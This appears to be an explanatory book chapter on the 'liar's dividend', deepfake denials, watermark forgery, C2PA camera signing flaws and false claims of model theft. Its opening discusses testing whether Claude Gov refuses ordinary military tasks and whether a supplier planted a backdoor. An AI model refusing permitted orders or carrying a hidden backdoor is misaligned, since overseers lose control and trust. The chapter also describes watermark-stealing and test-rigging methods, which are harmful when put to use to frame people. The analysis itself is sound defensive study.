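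Testers could also check the fear that Claude would refuse orders. Suppose they gave Claude Gov 30,000 realistic military tasks and it refused none. By the arithmetic used for Qwen, they could be 95% confident that the true refusal rate was below one in 10,000, provided that real operations resembled the test. They could give a competitor's model the same tasks and repeat the test for each new version. These tests would have addressed the D.C. Circuit's main concern far better than one episode at a health agency.

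The suspicion of secret poisoning is the hardest to resolve. Independent records of how Anthropic trained each version would help, as would technical proof that the delivered weights were the ones the testers had approved, but neither could rule out a backdoor that Anthropic had planted from the start. The Pentagon would face the same doubt about any other supplier.

Neither buyer told its supplier what technical evidence would be enough to end its suspicion. The Chinese regulator asked Nvidia for documents but published no standard for judging them. The Pentagon's condition was that Anthropic sign a contract, but the Pentagon's lawyers later argued that signing would not have removed the danger.

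## The liar's dividend: real recordings dismissed as fakes

In the disputes over Nvidia and Anthropic, the accusers were customers who could not see inside the product. When people dispute a recording, the accuser is often the person it incriminates, who knows whether it is genuine. A politician caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake, a realistic recording made or altered with AI. The politician needs no evidence for this claim because the public already knows that deepfakes exist.

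### Why education about fakes helps liars

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fakes. Most of the harms they list come from people believing a fake, but the last is that people will disbelieve something real. As the public learns how convincing fakes can be, a guilty person's denial becomes more plausible, so the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". If they are right, warning people about deepfakes, the usual remedy, makes this problem worse. They also expected liars to benefit from existing distrust of the news and from people's readiness to accept whatever suits their own side.

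*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a quantity that one can calculate. Suppose a voter sees a damaging recording that has passed a deepfake detector. Let g be the share of such recordings that are genuine before anyone runs the detector. Let s be the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the recording is genuine is

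g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)],

and the liar's dividend is one minus this probability. It is the doubt that a reasonable voter would still have about a recording that is in fact real.

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 90% of all recordings are genuine, one that the detector doesn't flag still has a 2.3% chance of being fake. If only half are genuine, that chance is 17%. The forensic expert Hany Farid estimated in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Nobody knows the figure for recordings of politicians in trouble. But a voter's doubt depends on the share she believes is fake, so a widely reported estimate can raise the liar's dividend whether or not it is right.

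Some cameras and editing programs can attach a digital signature that shows where a recording came from. If nobody could forge the signature (a large assumption), a signed recording could not be credibly dismissed as fake, but doubt about unsigned ones would grow. In the example with 90% genuine recordings, suppose 80% of the genuine ones carry signatures and none of the fakes do. Of every 100 recordings, 18 genuine ones and 10 fakes are then unsigned, and the chance that an unsigned recording is fake even though it passes the detector rises from 2.3% to about 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing. The penalty would fall on a bystander who films a beating on an old phone that cannot sign recordings, and the attackers could more easily dismiss the footage as fake.

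These figures leave out the denial, which should carry little weight. If innocent people always deny a fake recording and guilty people deny a real one half the time, a denial has a likelihood ratio of two in favour of innocence. If guilty people learn to deny every time, the ratio falls to one, and a listener learns nothing from the denial. A rational public would therefore stop rewarding the tactic once it became common.

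### Five experiments on false denials

People reward politicians for dismissing real scandals as fake, at least in surveys. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers then showed some of them a response that the politician had never given. One version said it was hard to know what to believe when so much information is false. The other blamed the politician's opponents in order to rally supporters. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no response. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

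When people read a written report of the scandal, both false denials increased support for the politician. Pooled across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the appeal to supporters by 0.21. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect.) In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, opposition fell from 58% to about 49%.

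The researchers had expected the rallying appeal to work mainly on the politician's own party. It raised support there by 0.28 standard deviations, but also by 0.17 in the other party. On average, members of the other party moved only from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing.

The tactic mostly failed against video. The researchers tested both denials in two experiments, and only one of the four results showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the rallying appeal in November 2022. The wording may explain part of the difference between text and video. Politicians facing a written report said the story was false, while those facing a video said it was a deepfake, which is more specific and perhaps harder to believe.

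The third experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This weakens the idea that deepfakes have given politicians a new advantage, since politicians could always issue a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues reply that plain denials may also work better than they used to, but their data cannot test this.

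It is also unclear whether the false denials worked by deceiving people. In three of the experiments, they had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the fifth, participants answered a more direct question about whether the politician had really made the remark, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back, whatever they thought had happened.

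False denials did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the media got the story right. Only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with, and one false denial may be too little to change such a general attitude.

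In the second experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, and the gain in support disappeared. The fact-check seemed to help, but the gain without it was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely significant, so there was little to remove.

These effects are for minor scandals about people who had left office. They were measured a few minutes after a denial, which came immediately after the news. A serving politician has more loyal supporters and can repeat a denial for months, but journalists can also keep repeating the evidence.

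### Video after 2022

The weak result for video is the finding most likely to be out of date. When Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2022, making a convincing fake video still took some skill. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that by 2026 anyone could make a photorealistic one in minutes with tools such as Veo 3 and Sora 2. Viewers who trusted video in 2021 because it was hard to fake no longer have that reason to trust it.

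Dismissing real videos as fake may have become more effective as more people learned about deepfakes. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. That fell to 8% in the repeat 21 months later, which also produced the only success against video. But the repeat took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and used participants from a different survey company, so growing awareness is only one possible explanation.

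In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a much larger effect with genuine video. In early 2024 they showed 182 participants in Germany one of two clips of American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an invented statement calling the video a deepfake or an invented apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

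This comparison overstates the benefit of claiming the video is a deepfake. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, and no group saw the video without any response, so the study cannot separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. The researchers estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points, about a sixth, arose because participants believed the video was fake. The harm of confessing could account for much of the rest.

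Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the videos as more likely to be manipulated, by about one point on a seven-point scale. But even those who had just read an apology for one of the speeches, and so an apparent admission that the recording was real, gave that video an average rating of 4.09, where 4 meant undecided. Suspicion of video was evidently high in this group even without a deepfake claim, though the sample was small and mostly students. As in the American experiments, the false claim had no measurable effect on trust in the media.

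Accusations from other people can also damage the credibility of a genuine recording. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) reports a two-wave experiment, with 788 participants in the second wave, that tested the effects of labeling an authentic political speech as misinformation or a deepfake. The labels made the speech less credible but did not change participants' views on the policy it discussed.

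It would be much more informative to show today's viewers a genuine video of a politician and compare how they react when the politician calls it a deepfake and when the politician says nothing. The experiment should also test a plain denial, because a politician who is willing to lie will choose between denying the event and calling the video a deepfake.

### What warnings do to belief in true things

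If Chesney and Citron are right, warning people about fakes will make them doubt genuine material. In two online experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help people identify the manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to call real ones fake.

Researchers have found the same problem with written news. Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020) asked nearly 3,000 Americans to judge the accuracy of headlines. A general warning about misleading articles on social media lowered belief in both false and true headlines. Tags on particular false headlines lowered belief in those headlines without lowering belief in true ones elsewhere on the list. About 29% of participants believed a false headline with no tag, compared with 19% when it was tagged "Disputed"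 and 16% when it was tagged "Rated false".

Fact-checks may be less precise than that result suggests. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in false claims but also made true information seem less credible.

Warning people about fakes can cause more mistakes than it prevents, even if it reduces their belief in fakes more than their belief in genuine material, because most people see far more genuine material than fake. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 videos someone watches are fake, and that a warning makes her 20 percentage points less likely to believe a fake and 5 points less likely to believe a genuine video. She will believe 10 fewer fakes and disbelieve about 48 more genuine videos. The warning may still be worthwhile if believing a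 fake harms her much more than disbelieving a genuine video, as it would if scammers were using the fakes to get her bank password.

Warnings can also fail to stop people from relying on fakes. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a deepfake and then answered questions about the guilt of the person in it. Most relied on the video even after an explicit warning that it was fake, including people who said they believed the warning. The way the task was framed may explain some of this, since participants asked to judge guilt from a video may assume they are supposed to use it.

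Together, the experiments support warning people about particular recordings rather than about fakes in general. A viewer who learns that one clip is fake, and sees the original it came from, has little reason to distrust the next clip. But someone has to check the clip first, and by then it may have been spreading for days. Platforms and governments probably like general warnings because they can prepare them in advance.

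### Two denials on 2 September 2025

On 1 September 2025 an Instagram account posted a video of someone dropping a black bag from a second-floor window of the White House. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*, reports that a White House official said the next day that a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance". Hours later President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, arguing that the building's windows do not open. Newsday quotes him as adding, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

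The official's statement is the main evidence that the video was real, and it came before the denial. Trump may not have known about the statement, in which case he was mistaken rather than lying. He also had little to gain from the denial, since the video showed only careless housekeeping. The denial spread because reporters had asked a president about a popular video, and news reports included the contradiction from the start.

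On the same day, Trump and the Pentagon published a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean. Trump said the strike had killed 11 members of a Venezuelan gang. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, suggested on social media that the video was AI-generated. According to Gizmodo, he had asked Google's chatbot Gemini about it. According to a Reuters report reproduced by Airwars, initial checks with a detection tool found no sign of manipulation, though journalists had not finished verifying the video.

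Venezuela's government then undercut the denial. The following week, the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said on state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and that none of the dead belonged to the gang, according to Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*. The deaths could have been real and the video fake, but claiming that the video was a computer animation was of little use to a government that wanted to accuse the United States of killing 11 people.

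### Netanyahu's five fingers

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released real videos of himself but could not persuade some viewers that he was alive.

Rumours of Netanyahu's death were already circulating when he gave a televised briefing on 12 March. In a blurred still from the briefing, a bulge in his palm looked like a sixth finger, and extra fingers are a well-known fault of older image generators. Fact-checkers at Snopes and PolitiFact quickly explained the illusion. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave some users the wrong answer, that the hand "clearly shows six fingers", and gave others the right one. NDTV quotes a correct reply, according to which Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand and the angle was misleading.

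On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, joking about his death and holding up both hands. Viewers objected that the coffee moved unnaturally. Grok labelled this video AI-generated too, and its reply to a user included the claim that "nothing like this real event exists", according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. Βλαχάκης (2026) reports in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") that one detection tool rated the video 96.9% AI, while other tools disagreed. When Netanyahu posted an outdoor video the next day, users noticed that a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. A Community Note, a correction written by X users, labelled that video fake.

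A video that a detector scores at 96.9% can still be unlikely to be fake, because the probability also depends on how likely a fake was before the test. Suppose the detector gives scores that high to 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine videos, a likelihood ratio of 18. If the odds that a prime minister's official account would post a fake proof of life were 1:999 before the test, they are 18:999 afterwards, a probability of about 1.8%. Those starting odds are a guess, but Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, also says that it takes much stronger evidence to show that an official government video is AI-generated than to show that a random TikTok clip is.

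People can also try several detectors until one gives the verdict they want. If ten detectors each have a 5% false-positive rate and err independently, the chance that at least one will flag a genuine video is about 40%. Real detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure, but a user needs a screenshot of only one false positive. Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly has a similar effect, since Grok gave both answers about the six fingers.

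Better evidence came from outside the disputed frames. The café posted its own photographs of the visit, and in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the café from September 2025. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. The human rights organisation WITNESS sent the video to three independent teams of experts, who all concluded that it was very likely authentic and attributed the smooth skin and blurred background to a phone's portrait mode. Two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results from their tools, but they could read the date on the café's terminal, which was in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed.

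On 17 March Netanyahu appeared in yet another video, this time with the American ambassador, who said he was glad to find him alive.

Chowdhury concludes that the evidence "did not matter", because people online had already made up their minds. This may be too gloomy. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count probably includes jokes and corrections, and is weak evidence of how many people believed the rumour.

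Netanyahu's case also falls outside the usual definition of a liar's dividend, because nobody was using the doubt to escape blame for what the videos showed. Iran stood to benefit from the rumour, and an agency linked to its Revolutionary Guards helped spread an early claim about an attack on the family. But there is no evidence that anyone planned the campaign against the videos, and many of the people who examined the coffee in the footage probably believed they were exposing a fraud.

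This kind of suspicion already takes up time that human rights groups could spend investigating what war footage shows. Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that they now check and document the authenticity of genuine footage in advance because they expect someone to claim it is AI-generated.

### Deepfake claims in court

A court can make it riskier to deny that a recording is real by asking for the denial under oath. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California while its Autopilot system was steering. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk about his public claims for the technology, including one at a 2016 conference that was available on YouTube. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued that the recordings might be deepfakes because Musk's fame makes him a frequent target. They did not claim that any particular recording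 was fake. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify, as Βλαχάκης recounts. Tesla settled the lawsuit in April 2024.

The order was a good response to the tactic because a company risks nothing by saying that a video might be fake, while the man in the video was there when it was recorded and would have to answer under penalty of perjury.

Criminal defendants have made similar arguments. Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, tried for their parts in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, suggested that AI could have created or altered videos of them. Courts convicted both men. Prosecutors in such cases rarely depend on a single clip. Reffitt's son, for example, testified against him.

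A failed claim that a recording is fake can still help the person who makes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander before the International Criminal Court who is shown on video giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. The judges may not believe him, but the claim can delay the trial, force an expensive dispute between experts and reduce the weight given to the recording. If prosecutors have 200 videos and an expert examination of each costs $5,000, a one-sentence claim that they are all fake could cost the prosecution $1 million. The commander's supporters can also repeat the claim outside the courtroom.

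Judges can't reject every objection that a recording is fake, because some recordings submitted in court are fake. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. A rule that made objections too difficult would help litigants who submit fakes.

American federal courts have a fairly low standard for authenticating recordings. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is genuine, and a witness who recognises the speaker's voice may meet that standard. The committee that advises on these rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c). Under this draft, a party who alleges an AI fake would first have to present evidence from which a jury could find fabrication. The party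 offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

Tesla's argument would fail at the first step, because being famous is not evidence that someone forged a particular video. But if a judge accepted a score like the one for Netanyahu's café video as enough evidence, the first step would stop few false claims of forgery. In May 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve, partly because courts had seen few deepfakes.

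It did release another proposal, Rule 707, for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The rule is not mainly about deepfakes, but it might keep juries from seeing a detector score presented on its own. Neither rule was in force by December 2026. A 2025 Louisiana law already requires lawyers to take reasonable care to verify their evidence. That may reduce fakes in court but does little about false claims that real evidence is fake.

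### How often the tactic succeeds

In the public cases described here, the denials achieved little. Tesla lost its argument, the Capitol defendants went to prison, and Venezuela's government changed its story. In Sudan, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in July 2023 that a leaked recording was AI-generated, but investigators later showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that Twitter users trusted his denial even less than they trusted a tweet containing an actual deepfake.

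But these cases are a biased sample. A false denial gets onto such a list only after someone proves the recording is real. If 100 guilty people called their recordings fake and 40 were never found out, researchers would have 60 known cases, nearly all of them failures. The other 40 recordings would remain disputed, alongside some that were actually faked. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos of politicians in Malaysia and Brazil whose authenticity people continued to dispute. Nobody can count those denials as successful or failed lies without knowing which videos are real.

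It is also unclear what should count as success. In 2017, Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, dismissed recordings of him making offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Voters re-elected him in 2019. The denial may have helped, or voters may have believed the tapes but cared more about something else. The second explanation would fit the experiments where support rose without a clear fall in belief.

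Researchers could get a better estimate by starting from the recordings instead of the denials. They could collect every damaging recording of a national politician that surfaced in a given year, note how each politician responded, and track each one's support in the polls. They would have to report the recordings that nobody could authenticate as a separate group, since it would include any real recordings that politicians had completely succeeded in passing off as fake.

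## Forged evidence against genuine images and honest models

A politician who calls a real recording fake usually has no evidence, but a forger can create some. He can copy a hidden watermark onto a genuine photograph so that a detector labels it AI-generated, or prepare a test that makes an independently trained model look stolen. The photograph still shows what happened and the model still works, but there is now false evidence against them from a test that people have good reason to trust.

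### How a generator marks its pictures

An AI company can add a hidden signal, called a watermark, to everything its model generates and later check for it with a detector. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output in a machine-readable form, and watermarks have become the main way to do this, according to *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Google's SynthID marks a picture by slightly changing its pixels after the model has made it. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that adding the mark afterward lets the same system work with any image generator.

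Other systems mark the random noise from which a picture starts. Many image generators begin with a long list of random numbers and turn it into a picture step by step. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open-weight model, the list has 16,384 numbers, and each is as likely to be negative as positive. To add a watermark, the company uses a secret key to choose the signs in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. The detector runs the generating process backwards to estimate the original numbers and checks whether their signs fit the key. Running the process backwards on an ordinary photograph also produces a list of numbers, but their signs fit the key no better than chance.

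### Copying the mark onto a real photograph

A forger can run the process backwards without the key, using a similar model to recover the starting numbers of one marked picture. The forger can then make small changes to a real photograph until it leads back to nearly the same numbers. The photograph barely changes in appearance, but the detector finds the company's mark in it. The forger can also use the recovered numbers to generate a new picture, such as an abusive one, that the company will seem to have produced.

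Wang and colleagues tested both methods on SemBind, a watermark whose designers had tried to protect it by tying its signs to what the picture shows. The simulated forger had one marked image and a copy of the company's model. SemBind's detector attributed up to 55.0% of the altered photographs and up to 46.2% of the new pictures to the company.

A forger would not have a copy of the model if the company kept its weights secret, but some attacks don't require one. The method in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) needs only a single watermarked image, and its developers trained their attack program without any real watermarked pictures. *WMCopier* (2025) describes a forger who has only a collection of watermarked images and does not know how the watermark works. The researchers reported the problem to Amazon, which watermarks its generated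 images, and worked with the company on defences.

A detector's advertised error rate doesn't account for forgery. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of a company's AI-generated pictures and wrongly flags one ordinary photograph in a million. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 990,000, enough to settle almost any dispute. But fact-checkers mostly receive photographs that somebody wants to discredit. If forgers have tried to add the company's mark to one in ten of the genuine ones and succeed 55% of the time, the detector will flag 5.5% of genuine photographs, and the likelihood ratio falls to 18.

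Text can carry a watermark too. In one well-known design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before it writes each word, then slightly favours green words. An ordinary 200-word text will have about 100 green words. A text that long would have 140 by chance only about once in 100 million times, so the detector attributes it to the model.

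A forger who collects enough of the model's writing can learn which words it favours, and then use those words in a threat or a racist essay. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev reported that an attacker with only a customer's access to the model could do this for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80% against leading watermark designs. A company accused of producing such a text could search its own logs, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results.

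### A detector that reports forgeries

Wang and colleagues argue that a detector should report a forgery as well as reject it. SemBind treats the forgeries it rejects like any picture without a watermark, so the company never learns that someone is copying its watermark.

Tripwire-WM stores a short coded description of the picture in the sizes of the starting numbers, which these watermarks otherwise leave random. A forger who copies the numbers also copies the description, so a photograph of a soldier might carry the code for a bowl of fruit. The detector reports the mismatch and can identify the picture the forger took the mark from. In a test against forgers who had the company's model, Tripwire-WM accepted none of their altered photographs and at most 1.8% of their new pictures, while accepting at least 99% of the company's real output.

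Earlier attempts to flag forgeries show how a defence can create false accusations. One looked for starting numbers that had drifted too far from the original watermark. It flagged only 20% to 24% of the new pictures made from copied numbers, but about 97% of genuine watermarked images that had been blurred.

Tripwire-WM depends on keeping two things secret, the key and the program that writes the descriptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program has no mathematical guarantee of security, and they assume that a forger cannot submit pictures to the detector. That assumption would be hard to maintain in a public service. According to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026), Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, and the free site also checks for AI media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. SynthID is a different kind of watermark, but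 any public detector lets a forger test attempts until one succeeds.

A public detector also helps people find its mistakes. Two weeks after the launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Nobody has shown that forgery was involved, and the politicians' word does not prove that AI wasn't used.

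A genuine photograph can also acquire an AI mark without forgery. If a photographer removes dust spots with an AI editor that marks its output, a detector will correctly report that AI edited the file, but a reader may conclude that the whole scene is invented. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could deliberately run it through such an editor.

An accuser who only wants a screenshot may not need an image that carries a watermark, because a chatbot can wrongly report one. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Google's chatbot Gemini to check an image that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that the image carried Google's watermark, but in the third test it reported that the image did not. In July, Schenk (2026) found in *Warning* that Gemini contradicted itself about the same video file and produced both false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.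 Schenk suspected that the chatbot was mixing up results within a conversation. A chatbot's report of a watermark is therefore much weaker evidence than the detector's own output.

### The Nikon Z6III and the flying pug

Camera makers have tried the opposite approach of marking photographs as real. Many follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera holds a secret signing key and a digital certificate that authenticates the key. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a short code from the image, called a hash, and signs it. Anyone can use the certificate to check the signature. If someone changes the image afterwards, it no longer matches the signed hash. According to Nikon's manual, the signed record can include the camera, the time and the photographer's name.

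A valid signature shows that a particular camera signed a particular file, but not that the scene was real, since a photographer could point the camera at a screen. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution checks whether the subject had depth, though as of December 2026 the service covered only still images.

Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. When he used a picture from an uncertified camera as one of the exposures, the Z6III signed the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

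Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. It told customers by email that the credentials on their existing images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance" (the email is reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*).

This applied to honest photographs as much as to the pug. Suppose a photographer had used the new feature in its first week to document police violence at a protest. The September revocation is no evidence against the picture, but a program that checks for revoked certificates would now reject its signature. An official who wanted to dismiss the picture could cite the failed check, so the photographer would probably have been better off not signing it.

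The revocation did not reliably stop the fakes either. PetaPixel reports that verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so the pug still passed on public sites. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. In *Photo news*, the German technology site heise agrees that Nikon could not solve the problem alone. For a while, the pug could pass on one site while a genuine photograph failed a stricter check elsewhere.

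Nikon had little choice, because its certificates could no longer be used to tell genuine signatures from forged ones. A trusted timestamp helps in some such cases. An independent service signs the photograph's hash and the time, which proves that the file existed by then. If a thief steals a camera's key in June, a checker can still accept pictures with timestamps from May. Canon includes such timestamps in a system for news organisations that it launched in May 2026 (Canon, 2026). Timestamps would have helped Nikon's customers less, because the flaw was there from the first day. At most, a timestamp from before Horshack discovered the flaw would have indicated that a picture was less likely to be forged.

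Horshack helped users by exposing a real fault. But an attacker could use the same kind of fault to discredit photographs he has never touched, by publishing one absurd image with a valid signature and letting the manufacturer withdraw the other signatures. *Nikon Image Space is no more* (Nikon Rumors, 2026) reports that Nikon's service was still disabled almost a year later.

### Making an independent model look stolen

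Developers sometimes suspect a competitor of copying their model. A competitor can steal the weights, or ask the model many questions and train a new model on the answers. A model trained on the answers will have different weights from the original, so the owner has to look for evidence of copying in its behaviour.

Ownership tests look for shared mistakes. The owner might teach a model that recognises images to give particular wrong answers to 100 unusual pictures, which form a kind of watermark. Alternatively, the owner can search a finished model for pictures on which it makes distinctive mistakes (a fingerprint). A copy will often repeat these mistakes, while a model that someone trained independently should rarely do so. A judge runs the suspect model on the pictures and calculates

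A = (pictures that get the listed wrong answer) / (all pictures in the test),

and finds that the model is a copy if A is above some threshold T.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that an accuser can rig an ownership test by choosing its pictures dishonestly. Small changes to a picture can make an image model give a wrong answer, and changes that fool one model often fool others that learned the same task from similar data. If the accuser fills the test with such pictures, almost any model for that task will give the wrong answers she listed, so she can falsely accuse whichever developer she likes.

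The researchers attacked six ownership tests, using Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, and models trained on two standard image collections. They knew nothing about Rekognition's design or training data and could only send it pictures. For one test, they set the threshold at 42.4%, halfway between the scores of unrelated models and those of real copies. Rekognition scored 68.4%, so a judge would have wrongly found that Amazon had stolen the model.

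Every false claim succeeded with thresholds of this kind. The strictest thresholds, based on the lowest score of any real copy, stopped one of the six attacks on both standard collections and another in a single setting, but they did not protect Rekognition. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train a few helper models.

Amazon's Rekognition gave the listed wrong answer on about two-thirds of a set of doctored pictures, which is a real weakness but no sign of copying. The task had only two possible answers, so a match meant only that the model was wrong.

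The accuser needs data similar to what the suspect's developer used, which could be hard to get for a model trained on private medical scans. The experiments also covered only image models, so they do not show that the same attack works on tests for large language models. But the problem extends beyond these six tests. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports false-claim attacks on three fingerprinting methods that made unrelated models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. It proposes fingerprints that must produce a specified target, which gives a dishonest accuser less freedom than a test that counts any agreement between two models as evidence.

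### Blaming another participant

In federated learning, many parties train one model together without sharing their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains a copy on its own patient data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest hospital could send harmful changes, so the server may compare the contributions and give a bad reputation to any hospital whose changes differ greatly from the rest.

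*Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) describes a system in which participants protect their privacy by swapping pieces of their contributions before sending them to the server. An attacker can give poisoned pieces to honest participants and send the server only good ones. The honest participants then submit the poisoned pieces under their own names and lose reputation, while the attacker gains it.

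The proposed defence has participants also rate one another. A hospital that keeps receiving bad pieces from the same partner stops swapping with it, and the attackers gradually become isolated. This should work if honest participants are common and can recognise a bad piece, but a subtle backdoor might look normal to them.

An honest participant can also look guilty even when no one has framed it. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for 5G Networks* (2020) considers participants who add random noise to their contributions to protect their users' privacy. The noise makes the shared model less accurate, so the server may mistake these participants for attackers and refuse to pay them. A low score is much better evidence that a contribution was unhelpful than that its sender meant harm.

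### Testing the accuser

Designers of ownership tests and watermark detectors have mostly worried about evasion, the problem these tests were meant to solve. Liu and colleagues found that most ownership tests concentrate on making sure a thief loses, and *WMCopier* notes that researchers have studied evading watermark detectors far more than forging watermarks. But a test that is hard for a thief to evade can be easy for an accuser to misuse. Lowering the threshold T catches more disguised copies but also wrongly flags more honest models, and the accuser can prepare her pictures with that threshold in mind.

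One remedy is to make the accuser commit to her evidence early. She computes a hash of her model and test pictures, and a trusted service records it with the date. If she changes a picture later, the hash will no longer match. This stops her from studying a competitor's model and then designing a test to incriminate it.

Liu and colleagues assumed such commitments throughout, and their attacks still succeeded because the doctored pictures worked on models that did not exist when the pictures were made. An early date proves only that the accuser prepared the evidence in advance. The researchers also knew of no existing model with such a timestamp, so an accuser could attack those models without this obstacle.

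The judge can also run the accuser's test on models known to be independent. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting the test if it flags all of them as stolen, but that rule seems too lenient. Suppose a rigged test flags 80% of unrelated models, and the judge tries it on ten. It will flag all ten only about 11% of the time, so the test would usually pass. Rejecting any test that flags two or more of the ten would catch almost every test like this. This stricter rule would reject a legitimate test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models only about 0.4% of the time.

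Such comparisons need suitable models. Liu and colleagues could train one of their small image models in 11 to 68 minutes, but training ten large language models for a single dispute would cost many millions of dollars. A judge could instead use existing models from other developers, as long as nobody disputes where they came from. An accuser who could study the judge's models might also design a test that flags the suspect model but not the judge's. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them, which would make it harder for a small developer to bring an honest claim.

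A judge could also create the test pictures instead of the accuser. For fingerprints, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, by deriving the pictures from the finished model. An owner has to add a watermark before releasing the model, so every owner would have to involve the judge before each release, although most would never make a claim. This remedy can't be used for two of the six tests, because one relies on the owner's training data, which a dishonest owner can doctor beforehand, and the other relies on questions that customers happen to send.

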